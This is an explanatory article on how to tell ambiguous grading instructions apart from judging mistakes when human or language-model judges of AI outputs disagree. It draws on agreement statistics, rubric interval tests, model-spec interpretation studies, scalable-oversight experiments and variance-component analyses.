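# Separating ambiguous instructions from judging mistakes when judges of AI outputs disagree

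## Two causes of disagreement among judges, and why they need different remedies

AI systems produce open-ended work, such as reports, summaries and software designs, that has no answer key. Developers therefore ask judges, who may be people or language models, to grade it against written instructions, and often more than one judge grades the same piece. When two judges disagree, they may have understood the instructions differently, or one of them may have made a mistake. Clearer instructions help with misunderstandings but do little for a judge who overlooks things, so anyone who wants to act on the disagreement has to find out how much of it comes from each cause.

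Suppose an AI agent has written 100 reports "for a policy audience", and two judges, A and B, mark each one pass or fail. Both pass 40 reports and both fail 30. Judge A alone passes another 20 and judge B alone passes the last 10, so they disagree on 30 reports.

All 30 disagreements could come from the phrase "policy audience". Judge A takes it to mean legislators and their staff, who want two pages and a recommendation. Judge B takes it to mean specialists in a ministry, who want the evidence and its uncertainties laid out. Twenty reports make a clear recommendation but cover the evidence superficially, so A passes them and B fails them. The other ten lay out the evidence but make no recommendation, so B passes them and A fails them. Neither judge has overlooked anything, and each could defend every verdict.

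The same tally can arise when both judges assume the reports are for legislators and agree on everything such a report needs, but are careless. Suppose 30 reports each contain a figure that contradicts their own source table, and both judges believe a report with such an error should fail. Judge A misses the error in 20 of these reports, and judge B misses it in the other 10.

### Agreement beyond chance

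A natural first step is to compute how well the judges agree. They agree on 70 reports out of 100, but two judges who flipped coins would agree fairly often too. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Its best-known measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were independent, given how often each judge passes a report. Judge A passes 60 of the 100 reports and judge B passes 50. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a report with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and both would fail it with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

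Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of judges and works even when some ratings are missing. It can also count small disagreements on a graded scale as less serious than large ones. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and for the 100 reports it is 0.397.

Kappa can be 0.40 because the judges had different audiences in mind or because they were careless. Variance components, which divide the spread in scores among items and judges, separate these causes somewhat better, but they can also mislead.

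### Specifications, readings and errors

The *specification* is everything from which a judge learns what counts as good: the task given to the AI, the judging instructions and the rubric, which is the list of grading criteria. A *reading* is an interpretation of the specification that is definite enough to determine the verdict on a case. Judges have an *interpretive disagreement* when their verdicts differ because each follows from a different reading that the specification allows. A *judging error* is a verdict that does not follow from any reading the specification allows, or that does not follow from the judge's own reading.

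A verdict is an error if it goes against the judge's own reading of the instructions, even if it would be correct under another reading. If judge A assumes the report is for legislators, and so should make recommendations, but overlooks this requirement and passes a report that makes none, A has made an error. A judge who assumed the report was for ministry specialists would also pass it, so anyone who saw only the verdicts would attribute A's error to a difference in interpretation.

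Some judging mistakes can be identified without asking how the judge interpreted the instructions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a model judge that graded code changes to Django, a web framework. Four coding systems had made the same effective change as the reference solution and changed nothing else. The judge gave three of them a score of 0.76 and the fourth a score of 0.24. No single interpretation of the rubric could justify both scores for the same change.

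Other cases are harder to classify. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two model judges scored answers against rubrics with explicit items. One item required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The judges gave very different scores to an answer that argued overriding the refusal could be justified. The paper attributes this to differences in strictness rather than ambiguity. That seems right here, because the answer flatly contradicts an essential item and no permissible reading of the item supports the lenient score. The explanation is less convincing for the paper's other example, an answer that names the correct hormone but explains it incompletely. Unless the rubric fixes how many points an incomplete explanation loses, a strict judge and a lenient one may both be following it.

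Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls the wider phenomenon *human label variation*, defined as plausible variation in the labels that people give to the same item, whether because the item is ambiguous, the labeller is unsure or several answers are correct. In one of Plank's examples, a person asked if everything is okay replies "I'm just mad at my agent", and labellers have to decide whether that means yes or no. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all hold, and distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention. Interpretive disagreement is narrower because it requires two readings of the specification.

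### Ambiguity, vagueness and what resembles them

A word can leave a verdict open because it is ambiguous or because it is vague, a distinction that Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) draw in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with an unclear boundary. Everyone knows what "tall" means, but no particular height makes a person tall. A term can be both. Even after "harmful" is defined as emotionally harmful, it can be unclear whether some texts are upsetting enough to count.

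Strictly speaking, "policy audience" may not be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of "aunt", which covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without having two meanings. "Policy audience" similarly covers legislators and ministry specialists. The practical result is the same as with ambiguity, because judges still have to fill in the missing detail, and everyday usage calls such gaps ambiguous too.

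The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness matters more in practice, because a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry points out that this does not work for a borderline case. Someone who says "child" can explain that they meant a young person rather than a son or daughter, but they cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Likewise, someone who writes a rubric asking for a "concise" report may never have considered whether a four-page report counts. In that case they have no original intention to explain and can only add a new rule by setting a page limit.

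For judging purposes, it is convenient to treat each sensible cut-off for a vague term as a separate reading. This resembles David Lewis's idea that vagueness is ambiguity among very many precise concepts, which philosophers dispute. According to the encyclopedia entry, people who learn that a case is borderline should suspend judgement, so two confident, opposite verdicts would both be unwarranted. Crispin Wright and Stewart Shapiro hold instead that competent speakers can judge a borderline case either way without being at fault.

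Judges with different tastes can disagree even when they interpret the instructions the same way. For example, if the instructions ask which of two reports the judge would rather read, two judges can give different answers without either overlooking anything. But if the instructions ask only about factual accuracy, a judge who marks a report down for its bullet points has made a judging error.

Judges may also lack information about the item. If a report relies on an unpublished survey, a judge who cannot see the survey may be unable to tell whether the report is right, and rewording the rubric will not help. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, call this kind of missing context "ambiguity" and reserve "disagreement" for differing perspectives and under-specified tasks. Their terms therefore divide cases differently from the linguistic ones, which matters when comparing results.

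The rating form can add differences of its own. Most forms use *forced choice*, in which the judge must pick exactly one option. A judge's *response set* contains all the options that the judge considers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model the ratings on an item as

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the share of judges who would hold each response set on careful reflection, $E$ describes how lapses of attention distort those sets, and $F$ describes how judges pick one option from a set. Say that nobody slips, that 40% of judges find only "pass" reasonable, and that 60% find both verdicts reasonable. If the undecided judges tick "fail" two times in three, 40% of all ticks are fails, although every judge considers a pass reasonable. Many combinations of $F$, $E$ and $\theta^*$ produce the same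 ticks, so nobody can work back from the ticks alone to what the judges thought.

### An error exists only relative to a reading

The weak point in the definition of judging error is that it depends on which readings the specification allows. If only the reading that the rubric's author privately intended is allowed, every judge who understood the rubric differently is in error, but if any reading a judge offers afterwards is allowed, almost nobody can be wrong. Somebody has to decide which readings are allowed before counting errors, or the count will depend on an unstated choice.

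Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) show in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* how much the definition of an error can affect the results. They reanalysed a dataset in which four people judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same people reviewed the pooled labels and reasons blind. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it departed from the consensus, the odds of error were 9.05 times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest. When they instead counted a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it, the odds were lower for ambiguous items, at 0.68 times those for the rest.

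The method accounts for some of the ninefold figure, since the researchers used the labelling patterns to identify ambiguous items. The sample was also small, with four labellers on one task. But the direction reversed on ambiguous items, where people who departed from the consensus mostly stood by their labels.

A judge's verdict can also match that of the person whose judgement matters without being supported by the specification. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to a campus. One names two travel options and their cost, and the other picks a single option in a few words, so each meets two of the rubric's four criteria. The rubric does not weight the criteria, so it does not determine a winner, however accurately a judge checks each one. A judge who chooses a winner may have guessed what the intended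 rater prefers.

### Sandwiching experiments

These distinctions are important in research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. An *overseer* is the person or model whose ability to judge AI work is being measured. Researchers compare the overseer's verdicts with a *reference answer*, a verdict that usually comes from experts.

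A common design is called *sandwiching*, after a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes roles for a model, non-experts and experts. The model can do the task but does not do it reliably. The non-experts understand what they want but lack some of the skill or knowledge to check the model's work. They try to get good results from the model without help from the experts, who come in only at the end to evaluate how well the non-experts did. In the paper's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then assess the outcome.

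Bowman and colleagues' first experiment used existing answer labels in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, and questions about a long story under a five-minute limit, while chatting with an unreliable assistant. With the assistant, they beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. With a fixed answer key, a wrong answer is nearly always a mistake rather than a different reading of the instructions, unless the key is faulty.

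It does come up in open-ended work. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, ran a sandwiching experiment on requirements documents for websites. They distinguished a *specification gap*, where users under-describe what they want, from a *verification gap*, where users cannot check what they get. For scoring, they wrote a detailed requirements document for each of 37 real websites and treated it as the user's true intent. Their method of asking users many small questions raised the share of requirements met from 0.359 to 0.554 with one model. Fixing the intent in advance gives the scorer a single reading, but it leaves out cases where users haven't settled what they want. Most of the users were also simulated by a language model that had been given the intent.

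Both causes of disagreement can affect the same task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy in this sense, but people do it easily. Deciding what a large set of experiments implies about the safety of a new model is both fuzzy and hard to supervise, so when an overseer and an expert disagree about it, the cause could be unclear criteria, flawed judgement or both.

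### What a wrong diagnosis costs

| Why the verdicts differ | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity, or a detail left open | The author states which meaning applies | Training judges to look harder |
| Vagueness | A stipulated cut-off, such as a page limit | Asking what the word "really" meant |
| Missing information about the item | Context or source data | More rubric text |
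| Taste, where the instructions ask for it | More judges, and a report of how they split | Arguing about who is right |
| Judging error | Training, time, checking tools, abler judges | Rewriting a clause the judges already read alike |

Chen and Zhang tested part of this on two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Extra context reduced their measure of individual uncertainty by 21.4% and 25.7% on the tenth of items where it was highest. Guidelines from group deliberation reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2% on the most disputed tenth. But when they added context to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% and 3.54%. The advantage of matching remedy to cause was not statistically significant once the items that received no remedy were included. The result supports targeting the worst cases more than sorting every item.

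A remedy can also appear to work when it has not. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the clauses on which model judges disagreed brought the judges closer to one another but not to humans. Standard validation can also lead to a worse choice of judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, and the model they selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable ratings per item.

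Mistaking one cause for the other gives a wrong estimate of an overseer's accuracy. Suppose judge A is the overseer and judge B is the expert whose verdicts serve as reference answers for the 100 policy reports. The overseer's measured accuracy is 70%. If the judges had different audiences in mind, the overseer made no mistakes, and the ambiguity of "policy audience" accounts for the missing 30 points. If both were careless, the overseer missed 20 faulty figures and the expert missed 10. Assuming they were right wherever they agreed, the overseer's true accuracy is 80%, because the expert's 10 misses also counted against the overseer. In that case, an evaluator who attributed all 30 disagreements to interpretation would put the overseer's accuracy at 100% and leave the 20 faults the overseer missed in the reports.

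The same confusion can make a new oversight technique look better than it is. If the training session for the technique happens to mention that the reports are for ministry specialists, overseers who had assumed they were for legislators could go from 70% to 100% without getting any better at finding a wrong number.

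## Checking whether the instructions settle the case

Before collecting more verdicts, an evaluator can check whether the specification settles a disputed item. If every reading the specification allows leads to the same verdict, at least one of the disagreeing judges has made an error, but if the allowed readings lead to different verdicts, both judges may be right. For rubrics made up of separate criteria, Pan and colleagues answer this question with a calculation.

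### The interval test

Take two responses, A and B. For each criterion, subtract B's score from A's, and call the list of differences $x$. A weighting $w$ gives each criterion a share of the total, and the shares add up to 1, so the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is A's lead over B. If $W$ is the set of all weightings that the rubric allows, A's lead can lie anywhere in the interval

$$\left[\min_{w \in W} w \cdot x,\ \max_{w \in W} w \cdot x\right]$$

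The rubric supports A as the winner only if the whole interval lies above zero, and B only if all of it lies below zero.

In the example about getting to a campus, A meets the criteria on travel options and cost, and B meets those on choosing one option and brevity, so $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.30, so A leads by 0.40. With weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, B leads by the same margin. If the rubric allows both weightings and every weighting in between, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40 and the rubric supports neither response.

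Each allowed weighting is a reading, because it determines a verdict. Two judges who agree on all four criteria can therefore pick opposite winners here without either making an error. Now suppose the rubric also requires a weight of at least 0.30 each for naming options and mentioning cost. Those two criteria then carry at least 0.60 together and the other two at most 0.40, so A leads by at least 0.20, and a judge who accepts the same criterion scores but picks B is wrong.

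The test also works for a single report that judges mark pass or fail, with the pass mark replacing the second response. Suppose a rubric for the policy reports has two criteria, a clear recommendation and thorough evidence. Each can have between 0.3 and 0.7 of the total weight, and the pass mark is 0.5. A report with a clear recommendation but thin evidence scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so the rubric does not settle whether it passes.

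If a rubric specifies only that every criterion counts for something, a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this the Pareto rule. Some prompts in use leave the weights just as open. For example, the judge prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists the evaluation dimensions and adds the instruction "Use your judgment to weigh the ones that matter".

It is often hard to find out which weightings are allowed. The best source is the rubric's author, who can state limits on the weights. Pan and colleagues also tried to infer weights from up to four earlier choices by each of 80 raters, ruling out any weighting that contradicted those choices. For two raters, no weighting fit. For the rest, the inferred weights settled 110 comparisons that the Pareto rule had left open. The rater had a clear overall preference in 106 of these, but in 16 of those 106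 the inferred weights favored the response the rater had not preferred.

The test also assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. If a rubric fails any report with a false figure, however good the rest is, the evaluator has to apply that rule separately.

### Do model judges notice when a rubric does not decide?

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to find out. They generated short answers to simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger, and had a program check them for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In 1,345 of the 4,200 pairs of answers, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion. The remaining pairs were control items with only one defensible verdict. Of these, 2,566 had a clear winner under the Pareto rule and 289 were equal on every criterion.

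In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so they could not misjudge the answers on those criteria. The instructions told them to label cases where the criteria conflicted "underdetermined" and forbade them to add weights or count criteria. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, got every control item right but still picked a winner in between 9% and 81% of the conflicts.

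Those picks were judging errors, since the instructions explicitly ruled out a winner. Some were caused by the order of presentation. On 766 conflicts, GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81% rate, chose whichever answer appeared as A, both before and after the researchers swapped the two answers. In 577 cases across the six models, the model picked the same answer after the swap. That answer was always the one that was better on more criteria, so the models had applied the majority rule that the instructions banned.

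An ordinary prompt doesn't include such a warning. When Pan and colleagues asked only which response was better overall, and allowed ties, the same models picked a winner on 97% to 100% of a subset of 849 conflicts. These picks are harder to call errors because some weighting supports each of them, but nobody can see which weighting the judge used. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for a judge giving a definite verdict without stating the extra premise it depends on.

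Reasoning almost eliminated the rule-breaking when the judges saw only the lists. Three models together made 2 unsupported picks in 9,720 judgements of conflicts. In one, the model overlooked an entry in the list, and in the other, the model acknowledged a four-to-one conflict but chose the majority anyway.

The task was harder when judges had to read the answers themselves. Each judge saw 200 conflicts in both orders, or 400 presentations. Under the explicit rule, two smaller reasoning models picked a winner in 84 and 31 presentations, while the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol never picked one. When the rubric left the trade-offs open, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 presentations, 119 of them without explaining how it had weighed the criteria. It picked a winner in only 8 of the 148 presentations where each answer led on one criterion, but in 23 of the 24 where one answer led by four criteria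 to one. It seems to have counted the criteria on which each answer led, which is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but the rubric did not specify it. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the explicit rule may not account for the whole difference.

### When judges score the criteria differently

The interval test takes the criterion scores as given, but judges may disagree on those too. Pan and colleagues examined this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of AI responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each chose an overall winner. They applied the Pareto rule to the criterion scores and checked the result against each rater's overall choice.

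The rule picked the wrong response in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%) when it used the rater's own scores, and in 780 of the same comparisons (28.8%) when it used the average scores of the other three raters. Using a single other rater's scores gave about the same error rate as using the average, so averaging does not explain the increase.

The 0.6% may make the rule look better than it is, because raters who already have a favourite may adjust their criterion scores to match. Even so, the gap is large enough that when the rubric settles a case using an expert's criterion scores, an evaluator cannot conclude that a judge who disagreed combined the criteria wrongly. The judge may have scored the criteria differently, either by interpreting "helpful" differently or by missing a false statement.

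MultiPref also contains some unusually clear examples of disagreement over how to interpret the instructions. In 23 conflicts, all four raters agreed on which response was better on every criterion, but in seven of these they chose opposite overall winners. Four of the seven splits remained among raters who also agreed on how much better each response was. In the 50 comparisons without a conflict where the raters also agreed on every criterion, they never chose opposite winners. The numbers are small, but this is the pattern to expect if the instructions don't say how to weigh the criteria against each other and raters weigh them differently.

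### Unclear words in rules for AI

The interval test works only with criteria that someone can score, and it is much better at finding missing trade-offs than unclear words. Suppose a rubric's only criterion is "suitable for a policy audience". Only one weighting is possible, so a judge's score reduces the interval to a single point. The rubric then appears to settle the case, even though the two judges from the opening example would still disagree about who the audience is.

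Model judges tend to choose a meaning for such words without reporting the choice, a pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues call *ambiguity collapse*. Their example is OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage" that people from different political traditions understand differently. A judge model has to adopt some interpretation to produce a score, but the score alone doesn't show which one.

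AI developers' written rules for their models' behaviour, known as constitutions or model specifications, have the same problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that the guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness" consists of only a few short scenarios. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing such principles with human decisions on varied cases, which would give a judge something closer to legal precedent.

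One way to look for unclear rules is to have several models apply them and see where the verdicts differ. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one of which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement on more than 85% of the conversations.

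Some of that could be error, so He and colleagues also told each model to interpret a rule either narrowly, by its wording, or broadly, by its purpose. When the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the model's verdict without either instruction usually matched the broad reading, though this varied by rule. If a model changes its verdict when told to read the same rule differently, that is better evidence that the rule is open to more than one reading than a disagreement between two models. It is still not conclusive, because a model told to read broadly may stretch a rule further than its wording allows.

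He and colleagues measure how open a rule is with entropy. They prompt one model with 12 interpretive strategies, adapted from the principles that courts use to read statutes, and calculate

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of strategies that lead to verdict $y$. If all 12 lead to the same verdict, $D$ is 0. If they split six to six, it is 1, and if they split eleven to one, it is about 0.41. Rewriting a rule can bring $D$ close to zero, but it can also change what the rule requires.

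Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found similar disagreement over OpenAI's Model Spec. They wrote user requests that set two values against each other, then asked three models whether 5,000 responses complied with the specification. Depending on the pair, two models agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges and corrects for chance, was 0.42.

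Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements came from interpretation rather than oversight, but they give three examples and no count. In one, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplies it. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out established science. The Spec's demand for factual accuracy can plausibly be read either way. Another example of this is less convincing. o3 failed a response about bank lending for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. The quoted part of Claude's reasoning does not mention disclaimers, so Claude may have missed the requirement.

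The rules surrounding a clause can also affect how a model applies it. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 57 simplified Model Spec rules, both one at a time and all together. The models were usually more lenient on a rule when they saw it among the others. Their verdict on the rules together conflicted with their separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

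Part of that increase may occur simply because more rules give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of cases under each rule, independently of the others, it would flag at least one violation in 4% of cases with two rules and 68% with 57. That would not explain why the verdicts on individual rules became more lenient. The leniency could come from missed violations or from reading each rule in light of the others, as courts do with clauses. Liao and colleagues were able to reduce the inconsistency either by training the judge or by revising the rules, and they conclude that both the judge and the rules contribute to it.

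### Disagreement among models is only a lead

Agreement among models does not show that a rule is clear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using models from different vendors, because models from the same family share biases and may interpret an unclear term the same way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that even independently trained models can converge on one reading of a contested word, making its meaning look settled. They describe a single-model check that paraphrases the policy several times and sends a case to human policymakers if the verdict changes. However, an error-prone model could fail that check even when the policy is clear.

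Disagreement also does not show that a rule is unclear, because a judge may barely respond to the rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of medical grading criteria and left the answers unchanged. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. But an answer cannot meet both a criterion and its opposite, so a judge that passes it on both has made an error.

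Somebody therefore has to read the disputed clause alongside the case, which sometimes settles the matter quickly. In one example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the rubric required output in Chinese, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, accepted English because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but this rubric did not allow it.

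## What agreement rates and variance components can and cannot show

Experts can disagree widely about a question even when it has a right answer. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) illustrates this with a puzzle called the Tall T's Game. Eleven specialists in electronic evidence, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, were shown 25 letter T's and asked to pick out the ones that were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. They gave nine different answers. Some pairs agreed on only 3 of the 25 T's, and the average agreement over all 55 pairs was 67%.

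Every one of these cases can be settled with a ruler, because each T's height differs from its width by more than 5%, so all of the disagreement came from errors. The best player got 24 T's right and the worst got 12. Grossman and Cormack, who later re-examined real disputes over legal documents, point out that lawyers sorting documents for a lawsuit agree at similar rates. In two earlier studies, pairs of reviews agreed on roughly 66% to 85% of documents, and some commentators took such figures as a sign that relevance is a matter of opinion.

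High agreement can mislead too. Two players agreed on every T, judging that none was taller than it was wide, but nine were.

An agreement rate reduces a table of ratings to one number. Variance components keep more detail, so they might seem better suited to separating errors from differences in interpretation.

### Dividing a score into components

Researchers usually estimate variance components with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests. Classical test theory puts all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory estimates separately how much of that error comes from raters, tasks and their interactions, as Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Researchers can then predict how much more reliable the scores would be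 with extra raters or tasks.

For judges who score items more than once, the model is

$$X_{ijr} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

Here $X_{ijr}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives item $i$ on occasion $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. $a_i$ is how far the item lies above or below that average, and $b_j$ is how lenient or strict the judge is in general. The judge-by-item interaction $c_{ij}$ is what remains of the judge's typical score for that item after subtracting $\mu$, $a_i$ and $b_j$. The residual $e_{ijr}$ changes each time the same judge scores the same item. Each variance component is the variance of one of these terms.

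Suppose judges A and B each score four policy reports from 0 to 10, and score them again once they have forgotten their first scores:

| Report | Judge A's scores | A's average | Judge B's scores | B's average | Report average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 8 | 9 | 6, 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7, 9 | 8 | 3, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 5 | 6, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All reports | | 6 | | 4 | 5 |

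The residual is the easiest component to estimate. A judge's two scores for a report always differ by 2, so the estimated residual variance is 2.

The interaction component comes from the differences between each judge's average for a report and the average predicted from that judge's and that report's overall averages. Report 2 has an average score, and judge A scores 1 point above average overall, so A's predicted average for it is 6. A's actual average is 8, a difference of 2. Across the four reports, A's differences are 0, 2, −1 and −1, and B's are the same with the signs reversed. Their squares add up to 12. Dividing by (4 reports − 1) × (2 judges − 1) = 3 gives 4. Because each average is based on two scores, this figure includes half the residual variance, or 1. Subtracting that leaves an interaction component of 3.

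The same method gives the other two components. The report averages have a variance of 6, of which the interaction contributes 3/2 and the residual 2/4, leaving 4 for the reports themselves. The judges' averages have a variance of 2, of which the interaction contributes 3/4 and the residual 2/8, leaving 1 for the judges. The total is 10, so 40% of the variance comes from the reports, 10% from the judges' general strictness, 30% from the judge-by-report interaction and 20% from inconsistency.

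Now suppose each judge had scored every report only once, giving the first score in each pair. The estimated report and judge components are still 4 and 1. The remaining differences again give a figure of 4, which combines the interaction and the residual. If the true interaction and residual components were 3 and 2, this figure would average 5 over many such tables. Without repeat scores, the residual can't be estimated separately and subtracted. Most datasets of judgements on AI outputs have this limitation, because a second rating from the same judge costs as much as the first.

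### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave these components more memorable names in their 2021 book *Noise*. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises them with examples. *Level noise* is the difference between people's average judgements, as when some criminal judges give harsher sentences than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

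Level noise corresponds to the judge component and pattern noise to the judge-by-item interaction. When judges rate the same items more than once, occasion noise corresponds to the residual. When each judge rates each item only once, pattern noise and occasion noise cannot be separated.

If two judges score a report differently because each follows an allowed reading of the instructions, the difference counts as pattern noise, even though it may be acceptable. The word "noise" fits better in insurance, where an insurer wants a single price for a policy, whichever underwriter handles it.

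### Why readings and errors can produce identical scores

In the table above, judge A gives report 2 an average score of 8, and judge B gives it an average of 2. This could have happened in at least two ways.

In the first case, the instructions don't specify the report's audience. Judge A scores it as a report for legislators, and judge B scores it as a report for ministry specialists. Both scores follow from readings that the instructions allow.

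In the second case, the instructions specify legislators and both judges know it. But B wrongly believes that the recommended policy is already law, and so considers the report pointless. B still believes this on the second occasion and gives another low score.

The scores are the same in both cases, and this holds for whole datasets. Let $m_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ would give item $i$ over many repetitions, so that

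$$X_{ijr} = m_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

If judges disagree because they read the instructions differently, $m_{ij}$ is the score item $i$ deserves under judge $j$'s reading. If they disagree because of misconceptions, the item deserves one score, $t_i$, and judge $j$'s false belief about the item adds $m_{ij} - t_i$. For any set of readings, there is a set of misconceptions that produces the same $m_{ij}$ for every judge and item. If the residuals also have the same distribution, any given table of scores is equally likely under both explanations.

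The variance components must then match too, because they depend only on the scores. Adding reports, judges or repeat ratings makes the estimates more precise, but they converge on the same values in both worlds. The same argument applies to pass-or-fail verdicts, with $m_{ij}$ as the probability of a pass. Statisticians say the two causes are not *identifiable* from such data.

Misconceptions can affect many items in the same way, as differences in interpretation usually do, so a consistent pattern of disagreement doesn't rule out a mistake. If judge A scores every report with a recommendation higher than judge B does, this suggests a difference in interpretation. But the same pattern could arise if judge B wrongly believes that the rubric requires every recommendation to include costings and marks down reports that lack them.

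Chew and colleagues' measurement framework for human labelling has terms for each person's stable interpretation of an item, the item's difficulty, the person's general tendencies and momentary lapses. To look for interpretation in their data on sentence pairs, they used the four labellers' later judgments of one another's labels and reasons. They estimated how much the acceptance of a label depended on the particular combination of labeller and judge. This component had a variance of 0.23, compared with 0.94 for items and 1.16 for how readily the judges accepted labels in general.

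Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that people interpreted the sentences differently, but they warn that it is not proof. Two people may keep accepting each other's labels because they share a faulty shortcut, such as relying on words that the two sentences have in common, or because they are both experts in a group that includes novices. The estimate comes from only 16 combinations, and in four of them people judged their own labels, which alone could produce some of the effect.

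Repeat ratings do reveal whether a judge is consistent, but consistency is a different matter from correctness:

| | The verdict follows from an allowed reading | The verdict is an error |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gives the same verdict again | The judge keeps to one reading | The judge keeps the same misconception |
| The judge gives a different verdict | The judge wavers between readings | The judge is careless on one occasion |

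A second rating helps separate the two rows, but not the columns. A judge who thinks of legislators on Monday and ministry specialists on Tuesday adds to the residual without making an error on either day. Errors can also end up in the item component. If every judge mistakenly believed that the policy in report 2 was already law, they would all give it a low score and the report would look bad.

### Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench

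*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is one of the largest analyses of this kind. It uses part of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical AI, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether a model's response met a criterion. Each of the 29,511 cases combined a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

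Differences in the physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for the other 81.8%.

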